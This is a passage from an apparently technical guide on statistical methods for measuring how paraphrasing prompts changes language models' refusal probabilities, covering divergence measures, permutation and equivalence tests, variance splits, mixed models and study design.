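$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same prompt, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels from anywhere in the data. If every difference counts as 1, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. The researcher can also place refusal, partial refusal and compliance at 0, 1 and 2 and square the distances, so that a change from refusal to compliance counts four times as much as one from refusal to partial refusal. This is useful when most flips involve partial refusals, as in Larsen's data, but the choice of distances is a judgment and affects the result. Alpha also allows for missing labels, but it does not correct the bias that arises if one wording causes most of them.

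### Comparing two wordings by their probabilities

All of these measures were designed to describe agreement among answers, while paraphrase sensitivity is a change in probabilities. The most direct measure of that change is the difference in refusal probability, $p_2 - p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability for the original wording and $p_2$ is the probability for the rewording. This difference is easy to interpret and shows the direction of the change, but averaging it across prompts can let increases on some cancel decreases on others.

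With more than two labels, *total variation distance* covers all of them:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

$P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of label $k$ under the two wordings. The total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change label to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the original wording gets 60% refusals, 20% partial refusals and 20% compliance, and the rewording gets 60%, 40% and none. The refusal probability is unchanged, but the distance is 0.2. With only two labels, the distance is the absolute difference in $p$.

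*Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, $M$:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100% probability. A fall in refusal probability from 0.6 to 0.3 gives 0.07, while a fall from 0.3 to 0 gives 0.17. It averages two *Kullback–Leibler divergences*, which compare $P$ and $Q$, the answer distributions under the two wordings, with their mean. Some studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare $P$ with $Q$ directly, but it becomes infinite if a label occurs under the first wording and never under the second, which happens often with ten answers per wording.

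These distances are never negative, so sampling randomness raises them on average. If $p$ is 0.5 for both wordings and the researcher draws ten answers to each, the observed refusal rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. With 100 answers to each, the average difference will still be about 6 points.

The flip rate between wordings has a simple relation to the difference in $p$. Take one random answer to each wording, find the chance that they disagree, and subtract the average chance that two answers to the same wording disagree. The result is exactly

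$$(p_2 - p_1)^2$$

When rewording a prompt lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.3, answers to different wordings disagree 54% of the time, while answers to the same wording disagree 45% of the time on average. A 30-point drop in $p$ therefore produces an excess of only 9 points in the flip rate. Even an excess of 1 point could mean that $p$ moved by 10 points on every prompt.

The subtraction works only if the baseline includes reruns of both wordings. Suppose the refusal probability $p$ is 0.5 for the original and 0.9 for the rewording. Two answers to the original disagree half the time, and an answer to the original disagrees with an answer to the rewording just as often. A study that reran only the original would therefore find no excess disagreement, even though refusals rose by 40 percentage points. The same would happen with any rewording, because an answer that is equally likely to be a refusal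 or not disagrees with any other answer half the time. Resampling baselines that use only the original wording are therefore least reliable for borderline requests.

A flip rate can miss more when the model strongly prefers one answer. In *Compared to What?*, Qwen 3 32B read short biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a small but very clear effect. The flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than for ordinary paraphrases, because the model's preferences were usually far too strong for a shift of that size to reverse them.

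In simulations, the same study found Jensen–Shannon divergence much better than the flip rate at detecting effects. Part of this advantage arose because the divergence was calculated from the model's exact probabilities, while the flip rate was calculated from single random answers. For a yes-or-no question, a researcher can read these probabilities from an open model's next-token distribution. But no single token determines whether a free-text answer is a refusal, and many companies do not release token probabilities. Researchers who study refusals must usually estimate the distribution from repeated answers, which removes much of the advantage.

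### An early application to moral judgments

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that treated moral verdicts as probabilities. It tested 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of driving on. The other 680 were hard cases, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life.

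Each scenario appeared in six question forms, which combined three question styles with two orders of the actions. The models answered each form five times for the clear cases and ten times for the hard ones, at temperature 1. Scherrer and colleagues then estimated the probability of each action under each form and averaged over the forms to get what they call the *marginal action likelihood*.

They measured uncertainty and inconsistency separately. Uncertainty is the entropy of the answers within each question form, averaged over the forms. Inconsistency is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each form's answer distribution from the mean of all six distributions, which extends Jensen–Shannon divergence to more than two distributions. The two add up to the entropy of the marginal action likelihood.

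A model that always picks the first option listed shows why the separation is useful. It has no uncertainty within any form, but reversing the order of the options reverses its answer. Averaged over the forms, each action gets a probability of 0.5, the same as for a model that tosses a coin every time. Inconsistency distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

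Several of the smallest models looked uncertain even in the clear cases, for two reasons. Three small OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were fairly certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and traced these changes to the order of the options and the style of question. Small models from Google and the research project BigScience gave similar answer distributions under every form but were uncertain within each one.

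Sampling randomness affects both scores. If a model were equally likely to choose either action under every form, the form would have no effect, but the expected inconsistency would still be about 0.14 with five answers per form and about 0.06 with ten. Both values are well below the 0.4 cut-off that Scherrer and colleagues used to call a model inconsistent, so chance cannot explain the models above it. Their cut-off for uncertainty, an entropy of 0.7, corresponds to an 80–20 split and is more vulnerable to sampling error. A model that splits 70–30 has an entropy of 0.88, but the expected estimate from five answers is 0.71, so its uncertainty could easily be underestimated.

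The question forms also changed the answer format, so the inconsistency reflects more than paraphrase sensitivity. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, Scherrer and colleagues set each action's probability to 0.5. This treats a persistent refusal to judge as an even split between the two actions, and it creates apparent inconsistency if the model refuses under only some forms.

### Testing for a difference

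Scherrer and colleagues described the answer distributions without testing whether the differences between forms exceeded chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a formal test for such differences that works on free text and needs no labels. The researcher draws the same number of answers to an original prompt and an altered one, and a text encoder scores how similar any two answers are. The method compares the similarity scores among answers to the original prompt with the scores between those answers and the answers to the altered prompt, using Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference.

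To find out how large a gap chance would produce, the researcher pools all the answers, deals them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates the gap. This is a *permutation test*. With $B$ random deals, of which $b$ give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

The test shuffles the answers and not the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are not independent.

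Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical question with a role added to the prompt, such as "Act as a comedian." For GPT-4, the comedian role gave a divergence of 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. The doctor role gave 0.22, which was not significant. Chance alone readily produces gaps of that size in this test, so the divergence means little without the permutation test.

The choice of encoder determines which changes the test can detect. The test may count a difference in tone between two refusals as a change, even though the user gets no help either way. When the test detects no change, Rauba and colleagues conclude only that the chosen similarity score shows no detectable shift in meaning. For refusals, it is therefore better to label the answers and run the permutation test on the labels.

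With two labels, *Fisher's exact test* computes the p-value by counting every possible way to deal the answers into two groups, so it needs no random deals. Suppose a model refuses six of ten times under one wording and three of ten under another. If someone shuffled the twenty answers, nine of which are refusals, and dealt them into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three refusals in 37% of deals. The p-value is therefore 0.37, and the result is quite compatible with the wording having no effect.

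It is also compatible with a large effect. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to +72 percentage points. If the true probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, ten runs per wording would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

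where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For 0.6 and 0.3, $n$ is about 42 runs per wording. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and needs about 48. To tell 0.5 from 0.4, the formula gives about 390.

Permutation tests can also show that an apparent pattern is no stronger than chance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether features of the judges' instructions, such as length or choice of verb, explain how well judge models agree, measured by Cohen's kappa. Grouping the instructions by feature appeared to explain 26% to 48% of the variation in kappa. Random groupings explained just as much on average, because with only five paraphrases at a time, almost any grouping fits some of the differences.

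The meaning of a non-significant result depends on the test's null hypothesis. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to invent alien creatures and scores how original they are, tested whether its standard prompt and five rewordings rank models in the same order, using ten answers per model for each wording. The null hypothesis was that the rankings are unrelated, so a significant result was evidence of agreement. Few pairs of wordings reached significance, and the study names sampling noise as a possible reason. Noise can make wordings look inconsistent in this kind of test, whereas it can make them look consistent in a test like Fisher's, where the null hypothesis is that the wordings don't differ.

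### Showing that wording makes no difference

Finding no significant difference does not show that a model is robust to rewording. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model leaves its performance unchanged, points out that a small enough test cannot detect any difference. If a non-significant result were enough to show robustness, the easiest way to make a model look robust would be to run it only a few times.

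An *equivalence test* replaces the usual starting assumption of no difference with the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. The researcher sets this margin beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. To reject the assumption, the standard method, called *two one-sided tests*, tests separately whether the difference is below the upper margin and above the lower one. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

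For the model that refused six of ten times with one wording and three of ten with the other, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +65 points, so the data would not show equivalence within any reasonable margin. Showing equivalence takes many runs. If $p$ is 0.5 for both wordings and the margin is 10 points, a study needs about 430 runs per wording for an 80% chance of showing it. If $p$ is 0.05 for both, about 80 are enough, because the answers vary less.

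The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. For refusals, the margin might depend on the request, since a 5-point rise in refusals may hardly matter for requests for poems but would matter for questions about a drug overdose.

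*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that its data would satisfy. In the six-and-three example, that margin would be 65 points, which shows how weak the evidence is. The study's sample was also so large, at more than 11,000 pairs of trials, that even an effect too small to matter would have been statistically significant.

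A difference can be statistically significant but negligible in size. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on a set of puzzles in English and Korean and found a significant difference in accuracy between the languages for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models that did well enough to compare passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

The paraphrase check by Li and colleagues is more informative when read against a margin. With a margin of 10 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 would pass, because their 95% intervals for the change after rewording stay inside it. Jev would fail, because its interval reaches −22. Li and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, so this reading is after the fact.

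### Testing many prompts at once

A study with 500 prompts could run Fisher's test on each. If wording had no effect on any of them, a 5% significance level would allow up to 25 false alarms on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0001 here. With five runs per wording, the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give is 0.008, so no prompt could reach significance, not even one that the model always refuses in one wording and never in the other. With ten runs per wording, only a complete reversal like that would reach significance.

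The same problem affects Rauba and colleagues' table of roles. It has 72 comparisons (eight roles for each of nine models), and 18 have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the effects are very probably real. But the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0007, and only two p-values are below even 0.001. The table is therefore better evidence that roles change answers in general than that any one role changes a particular model's answers.

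A single test on all the prompts is more powerful when the question is whether wording matters at all. If each wording was run once on every prompt, the usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the prompts that flipped and checks whether more of them flipped in one direction than in the other. It can detect a change in the overall refusal rate, but not sensitivity that goes equally in both directions. If 50 prompts flip from refusal to compliance and 50 others flip from compliance to refusal, the test shows no difference.

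With repeated runs, a permutation test can detect changes in both directions. The researcher calculates the distance between the answers to the two wordings of each prompt and averages it over all prompts. The researcher then shuffles the answers between wordings within each prompt, so that differences between requests do not count as effects of wording. *Compared to What?* applied this test to 100 medical cases with three yes-or-no questions about care, using ten answers per prompt at temperature 0.7. The edits changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than resampling alone would produce.

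Prompts on which all twenty answers agree contribute nothing to such a test. In this study, between 7 and 80 of the 100 cases had any disagreement, depending on the combination, so the effective sample size was often much smaller than 100. On the question of whether patients could manage at home, swapping the gender changed the answers of two Llama models by almost the same amount, a divergence of about 0.02. The change was significant only for the larger model, because its answers varied less between reruns. Counting significant results would therefore wrongly suggest that the larger model is more sensitive to wording.

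Of the 14 combinations whose effects exceeded sampling noise, 2 had significantly larger effects than paraphrases of the same cases. This drop may be partly due to the tests, since the comparison with paraphrases used different statistics and required stronger evidence.

Finally, prompts are often related to one another. The 285 prompts that Li and colleagues used come from only 34 basic scenes, many of which appear several times with a different breed of dog or a person of a different age. A model that reacts to the wording of one scene will probably react the same way to its variants. Li and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole scenes at random, a method known as a *cluster bootstrap*. Jev, for example, chose the creature 5.6 points less often after rewording. Treating its answers as independent would have given an interval of about −9 to −2, suggesting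 a clear effect of wording. The interval based on scenes runs from −22 to +10, which includes zero.

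## Splitting variation between wording and sampling

Comparing two wordings can show that rewording changed the refusal probability. To measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording and how much from sampling, a researcher needs a *crossed design*, which means writing every request in several wordings and running every wording several times.

### The split for one request

Suppose a request has five wordings, which the model refuses with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A user picks one of them at random and sends it once. If a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the average result is 0.4 and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This total has two parts:

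$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2$$

$K$ is the number of wordings, $p_j$ is the refusal probability of wording $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. The first sum is the average variance among reruns of one wording, which comes from sampling. The second is the variance of the refusal probabilities across wordings, which comes from wording. The equation holds because the first sum equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_j^2$ and the second equals the average of $p_j^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, so together they equal $\bar p - \bar p^2$.

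| Refusal probability | Sampling: $p(1-p)$ | Wording: $(p-0.4)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Sampling accounts for 0.22 of the 0.24, or 92%, even though the model refuses the last wording three times as often as the first. Wording can therefore account for a small share of the variation and still make differences that matter a lot to users.

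The same numbers give the flip rates. Two runs of the same wording disagree 44% of the time on average, and two runs of different wordings disagree 49% of the time. Changing the wording adds only 5 percentage points, which is the average of $(p_2-p_1)^2$ over the ten pairs of wordings.

A second model refuses the five wordings with probabilities 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is again 0.4 and the total variance again 0.24, but all of the variance comes from wording. Rerunning the same wording always gives the same result, while two different wordings give different results 60% of the time. Someone refused by the first model has a fair chance of getting help by sending the same message again, but someone refused by the second would have to reword it.

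Some real refusals look more like the second model's. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, using nine phrasings and running each three times. The model never refused one phrasing that asked for a list, but it refused phrasings that asked for advice about doctors or nursing homes 64% to 84% of the time. If we take refusal rates of 0 for the list phrasing and 0.74, the middle of that range, for an advice phrasing, wording accounts for at least 59% of the variance across the two. The share would be higher if the model always refused for some cities and never for others. However, the phrasings are not strict paraphrases, because "If you had to pick a doctor in Denver for a family member" asks for a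 personal choice, which a model may have reason to decline.

### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose a researcher runs each of the five wordings once, and the model helps with the first three and refuses the last two. The second model always gives these answers, but the first gives them about 10% of the time, and a model that refuses each wording with probability 0.4 gives them about 3% of the time. The researcher can't tell from these five answers how much of the variation would remain if they ran the same wordings again.

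In *Brittlebench*, a large study at Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases. They then split the variance in correctness between the question and the alteration. The alterations accounted for up to half of a model's variance. But each version ran only once, so Romanou and colleagues describe this part as an upper bound that includes any sampling randomness. For the first model in the example, the same method would on average attribute all the variation within the request to wording, when the true share is 8%. The bound is probably much closer to the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, which Romanou and colleagues ran at temperature zero.

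Several runs per wording make the split possible, but the obvious calculation still exaggerates the effect of wording. With five runs, the observed refusal rate of a wording can easily be 0.2 or 0.6 when the true probability is 0.4. This sampling error spreads the observed rates further apart than the true probabilities. If $s^2$ is the sample variance of the observed rates, dividing by $K-1$ as usual, its expected value with $n$ runs per wording is

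$$E[s^2] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n}$$

For the five wordings this is 0.025 + 0.22/5 = 0.069, of which 0.044 is sampling noise. A researcher who treated the observed rates as the true rates would attribute about 24% of the total variance to wording instead of 8%.

The correction subtracts an estimate of the noise:

$$\hat B = s^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n-1}$$

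Here $\hat p_j$ is the observed refusal rate of wording $j$. The divisor is $n-1$ instead of $n$ because $\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)$ tends to underestimate the true $p_j(1-p_j)$ in small samples. With one run per wording, the correction is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined.

On average, $\hat B$ is 0.025 in the example, slightly more than the 0.02 in the table. The larger figure applies if the five wordings are a sample of the many ways people might ask, as in a study of public chatbots. If only these five matter, as when a company tests its own five help buttons, the researcher multiplies the estimate by 4/5, which gives an average of 0.02.

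The correction removes the bias, but the estimate for a single request remains very uncertain. Suppose the model receives each of five wordings five times and refuses them 0, 2, 1, 4 and 3 times. The sample variance $s^2$ is 0.10, the noise estimate is 0.04, and $\hat B$ is 0.06. If it refuses them 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 times, $s^2$ is 0.04, the noise estimate is 0.052, and $\hat B$ is −0.012. Both results are quite possible with the same underlying probabilities. The standard error of $\hat B$ here is about 0.05, twice the true value being estimated, and more than a third of such tests would give a negative estimate.

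Averaging over requests solves most of this. With 200 similar requests, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.004. The researcher should keep the negative estimates in that average, since replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

### The split with entropy

Entropy splits the same way and suits answers with more than two labels. The entropy of the pooled answers equals the average entropy within wordings plus the *mutual information* between the wording and the answer, which measures how much knowing the wording helps predict the label. In the first example, the pooled entropy is 0.971 bits, of which 0.909 lies within wordings and 0.062 between them. Wording therefore accounts for 6% of the entropy, compared with 8% of the variance. In the second example, all 0.971 bits lie between wordings. The uncertainty and inconsistency scores that Scherrer and colleagues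 used for moral judgments are these two parts.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the split to factual questions. They call the part between paraphrases *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the question means to the model, and the part within a paraphrase *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning randomness in the answer. Entropy requires sorting the answers into classes, which ignores partial similarity between them, so Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers and split the variance of those numbers instead. The simpler versions are usually enough for refusals, where the labels are what matters.

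They took twelve answers to each question, divided among different numbers of paraphrases, and calculated the paraphrase share for two older models, Llama 2 and its chat version. The table shows the results on trivia questions. The baseline, one divided by the number of runs per paraphrase, is the share they would expect from a model with no sensitivity to wording.

| Paraphrases × runs | Baseline | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
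|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% |

The measured share for the base model rises from 34% to 53%, even though the model and the questions stay the same. Most of the 53% is noise that the correction above would subtract. Readers therefore need to know how many runs were used to measure a paraphrase share before they can interpret it.

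Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, since its share is higher in every design. The higher share could also come from their formula, which avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the paraphrase part and twice that constant to the total. A question whose twelve answers all match then gets a share of 50%. If wording had no effect and 40% of the questions got twelve matching answers, the average share in the 2 × 6 design would be 30% instead of 16.7%. Chat training can make a model's answers more uniform, so it could raise this average without making the model more sensitive to wording. Adding up each part over all questions before dividing, as Romanou and colleagues do over benchmarks, avoids the problem.

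### Many requests and a mixed model

A study with hundreds of requests can estimate all the parts at once with a *mixed model*, a regression that treats some effects as random draws and estimates how much they vary. If the study puts every request into the same styles, such as formal, casual and blunt, a suitable model for refusals is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the refusal probability of request $i$ in style $j$, and the left side is its log-odds, which can take any value. The constant $\mu$ sets the general level, $a_i$ is how readily the model refuses request $i$, and $b_j$ is the effect of style $j$ on all requests. The *interaction* $c_{ij}$ is the additional effect of style $j$ on request $i$. The equation has no separate term for sampling because each answer is a random draw, with probability $p_{ij}$ of being a refusal.

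Much paraphrase sensitivity may be in the interaction, $c_{ij}$, which is easy to leave out. Suppose slang raises the refusal probability of fifty requests about locks from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of fifty medical requests from 0.6 to 0.4. The average for each style is 0.5, so $b_j$ is zero, although every request's refusal probability changed by 20 percentage points. A statistical model without $c_{ij}$ would treat these changes as sampling randomness. The regression in *TRIAGE* (2024), a test of ethical decisions in mass casualty scenarios, includes random effects for the question and for the syntax of the prompt, but none for their combination.

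With one run of each wording, a researcher can still estimate a style's average effect across requests, but can't separate the interaction from sampling. Anand (2026) makes the same point about scores from judge models in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, and therefore ran every judgment three times. The reruns also have to be new samples. In that study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first stored copies returned by the service, so the noise appeared to be zero. In a refusal study, the same fault would make all the variation look like paraphrase sensitivity.

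When paraphrases are written separately for each request, the fourth paraphrase of one request does not share a style with the fourth paraphrase of another, so $b_j$ has no meaning. A single term for wordings within requests must then replace $b_j + c_{ij}$ in the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends mixed models for AI testing in a guide called AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* announced in February 2026. The guide applies this method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Tasks with the same average score can differ in both components. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but results on the table problems differed more from question to question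 and were more consistent on each one. Neither component measures the effect of wording separately, so a study of paraphrases would have to add one that does.

NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which has a larger margin of error. The 0.02 and the 0.025 in the earlier example differ in the same way, with wordings in place of questions.

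A crossed design can also include several models. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave twelve models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each combination. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance, the model 41%, reruns 11% and the combination of model and prompt 12%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and reruns 34%. The same answers can look sensitive or insensitive to the prompt, depending on what the researcher measures.

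The 36% does not measure paraphrase sensitivity, because only four of the ten prompts made minor changes to the basic prompt, while five added something substantial, such as an example or a creative persona. Haase and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that researchers who rely on single answers can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt or the model, and this applies to paraphrase tests too.

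Like kappa, these percentages depend on the choice of requests. Adding plainly harmless requests to a refusal study lowers the percentage attributed to wording. Researchers should publish the variances along with the percentages.

### When to buy wordings and when to buy runs

Every answer costs money, so a researcher has to choose between more wordings and more runs of each. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, helps plan this choice. It calls each source of error, such as the test question or the person marking the answer, a *facet*. In tests of language models, wordings and runs are two of the facets. As *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains, a generalizability study estimates how much each facet contributes to the error in a single observation, and a decision study then calculates the error in averages over several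 observations.

If the goal is the average refusal probability of one request over all the ways people might word it, wordings are the better purchase. With $K$ wordings and $n$ runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}$$

where $B$ is the variance between wordings and $W$ is the average variance within them. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, while the first falls with every new wording. The table shows the standard error for twenty answers, using the values from the first example ($B$ = 0.025 and $W$ = 0.22).

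| Wordings × runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 19 points |
| 2 × 10 | 15 points |
| 5 × 4 | 13 points |
| 10 × 2 | 12 points |
| 20 × 1 | 11 points |

Running twenty wordings of a request once each gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness. Running ten wordings twice each gives an almost equally precise average and lets you estimate how much wording matters for that request.

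Cox and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used the spread of GPT-3.5's answers to predict whether the answers were correct. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction 100, twelve runs of one wording scored 83.5 and four wordings with three runs each scored 87.4. Six wordings with two runs each scored 86.4, so using more than four wordings brought no clear gain.

More runs per wording are worthwhile when the goal is to estimate how much variation comes from wording and how much from sampling. For a large number of answers, the most efficient number of runs per wording is roughly $1 + W/B$. This is about ten in the first example, and two if wording and sampling contribute equally. Because $W/B$ is unknown beforehand, the researcher first needs a small pilot study to estimate it. More runs are also the right choice when the researcher is comparing two particular wordings,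 such as an official help text and its replacement, because other wordings are then irrelevant.

More runs or requests can't make up for having few styles when estimating how much a common style effect, $b_j$, varies. Zhu simulated a study in which a judge scored 210 answers under three phrasings of its instructions. Over 200 simulations, the method recovered the variance between phrasings correctly on average, but any single estimate from three phrasings is imprecise. Even with no other noise and normally distributed effects, a 95% interval from three phrasings runs from about a quarter of the estimated variance to 40 times it. With ten phrasings, it runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate.

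*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies a decision study to chatbots' brand recommendations to find out whether an audit needs more reruns or more models. However, its reported variance components come from a simplified fit that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit, so the fit cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

For a whole test set, the variance of the average refusal rate over $I$ requests, $K$ styles and $n$ runs is, on the probability scale,

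$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{IK} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IKn}$$

The four variances come from requests, styles, their interaction and sampling. The style term does not contain $I$, so adding requests cannot reduce it. Suppose sampling contributes 0.1 to the variance of a single answer and style only 0.001. In a test of 500 requests with one style and one run each, sampling contributes 0.1/500 = 0.0002 to the variance of the average, while style still contributes 0.001. Sampling therefore contributes 100 times as much variance as style to the answer an individual user gets, but only a fifth as much to the published refusal rate.

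In an analysis of 350,000 judgments, Anand found the same limit in benchmarks that use judge models to score answers. With a single judge, adding test questions raises reliability only up to a ceiling, because each judge favours some systems over others on every question. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 out of 1 when the reference was a panel of nine judges, and 0.80 when the panel included only the six current judges.

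### Messing's safety example

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, combines these methods in a framework called *total evaluation error*. The framework estimates the variance from test items, prompts, temperatures, judges and reruns, along with the interactions among them, then predicts the error of other designs. The aim is a confidence interval that reflects all these sources of variance, since the usual interval reflects only some.

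In one application, Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering hazards such as hate speech and violent crime, along with the answers that four models gave to them. Dropping three cases left 141 pairs of prompt and answer. Three judge models labelled each answer safe or unsafe under five versions of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight reruns of each combination, for 50,760 verdicts in all. About 94% of the pairs were safe, and most got unanimous verdicts.

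In the latest version of the analysis, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounts for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's instruction accounts for less than 0.5%. Each tested model's answer to each hazardous prompt stayed fixed, so these results don't show whether a model would refuse a reworded request, or the same request on another run.

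The percentages also refer to the variance of the benchmark's average score. Verdicts on a single item vary a lot between reruns, but averaging divides that variance by thousands of verdicts. It divides the variance from judges' general strictness only by three, the number of judges. A source with a tiny share of the average score's variance could therefore still be the main reason one answer gets different labels on different runs.

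An earlier version, from April 2026, reported shares of the total variance in the verdicts. Disagreement about particular items was the largest component, at 43.9%, and wording accounted for less than 5%. When Messing analysed the same verdicts on the log-odds scale, the share for disagreement about items rose to 87%. Neither figure is wrong, but a share means little unless readers know which variance it divides and on which scale.

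The framework is useful for planning. The April version predicts that using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of verdicts would cut it by only about 3% more, at 120 times the cost. A similar pilot for refusals would need to reword the requests, rerun the tested models, and pass their answers to several judges.

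The pilot would also have to check the answer format. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, one of five prompts did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. Messing left that prompt out. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts to 70%.

### A test on value surveys

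Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, do vary the prompt of the tested model. Other researchers have given language models questions from international surveys, on matters such as religion and abortion, and used the answers to place the models on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether the answers are stable enough for this. For each of twelve models and ten questions, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

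$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{seed} + \sigma_{prompt}}{\sigma_{culture}}$$

$\sigma_{seed}$ is the standard deviation of ten runs of one prompt, and $\sigma_{prompt}$ is the standard deviation of the answers to thirty versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question). $\sigma_{culture}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and its median was 0.87. Nguyen and Ahmad left out three cases that had no ratio because a model kept refusing to answer. Counting a constant refusal as zero variation would have made it look like perfect reliability.

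Some models really are unstable. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. But the ratio does not show how much of the noise comes from wording rather than sampling, for several reasons.

For the open models, the reruns used temperature 1 and the thirty prompts used temperature 0. The two standard deviations therefore measure variation at different settings, and their sum does not describe the model at either setting. Greedy decoding can also turn a small shift in probabilities into a complete change of answer, as in the earlier example where the refusal probability moves from 0.52 to 0.48.

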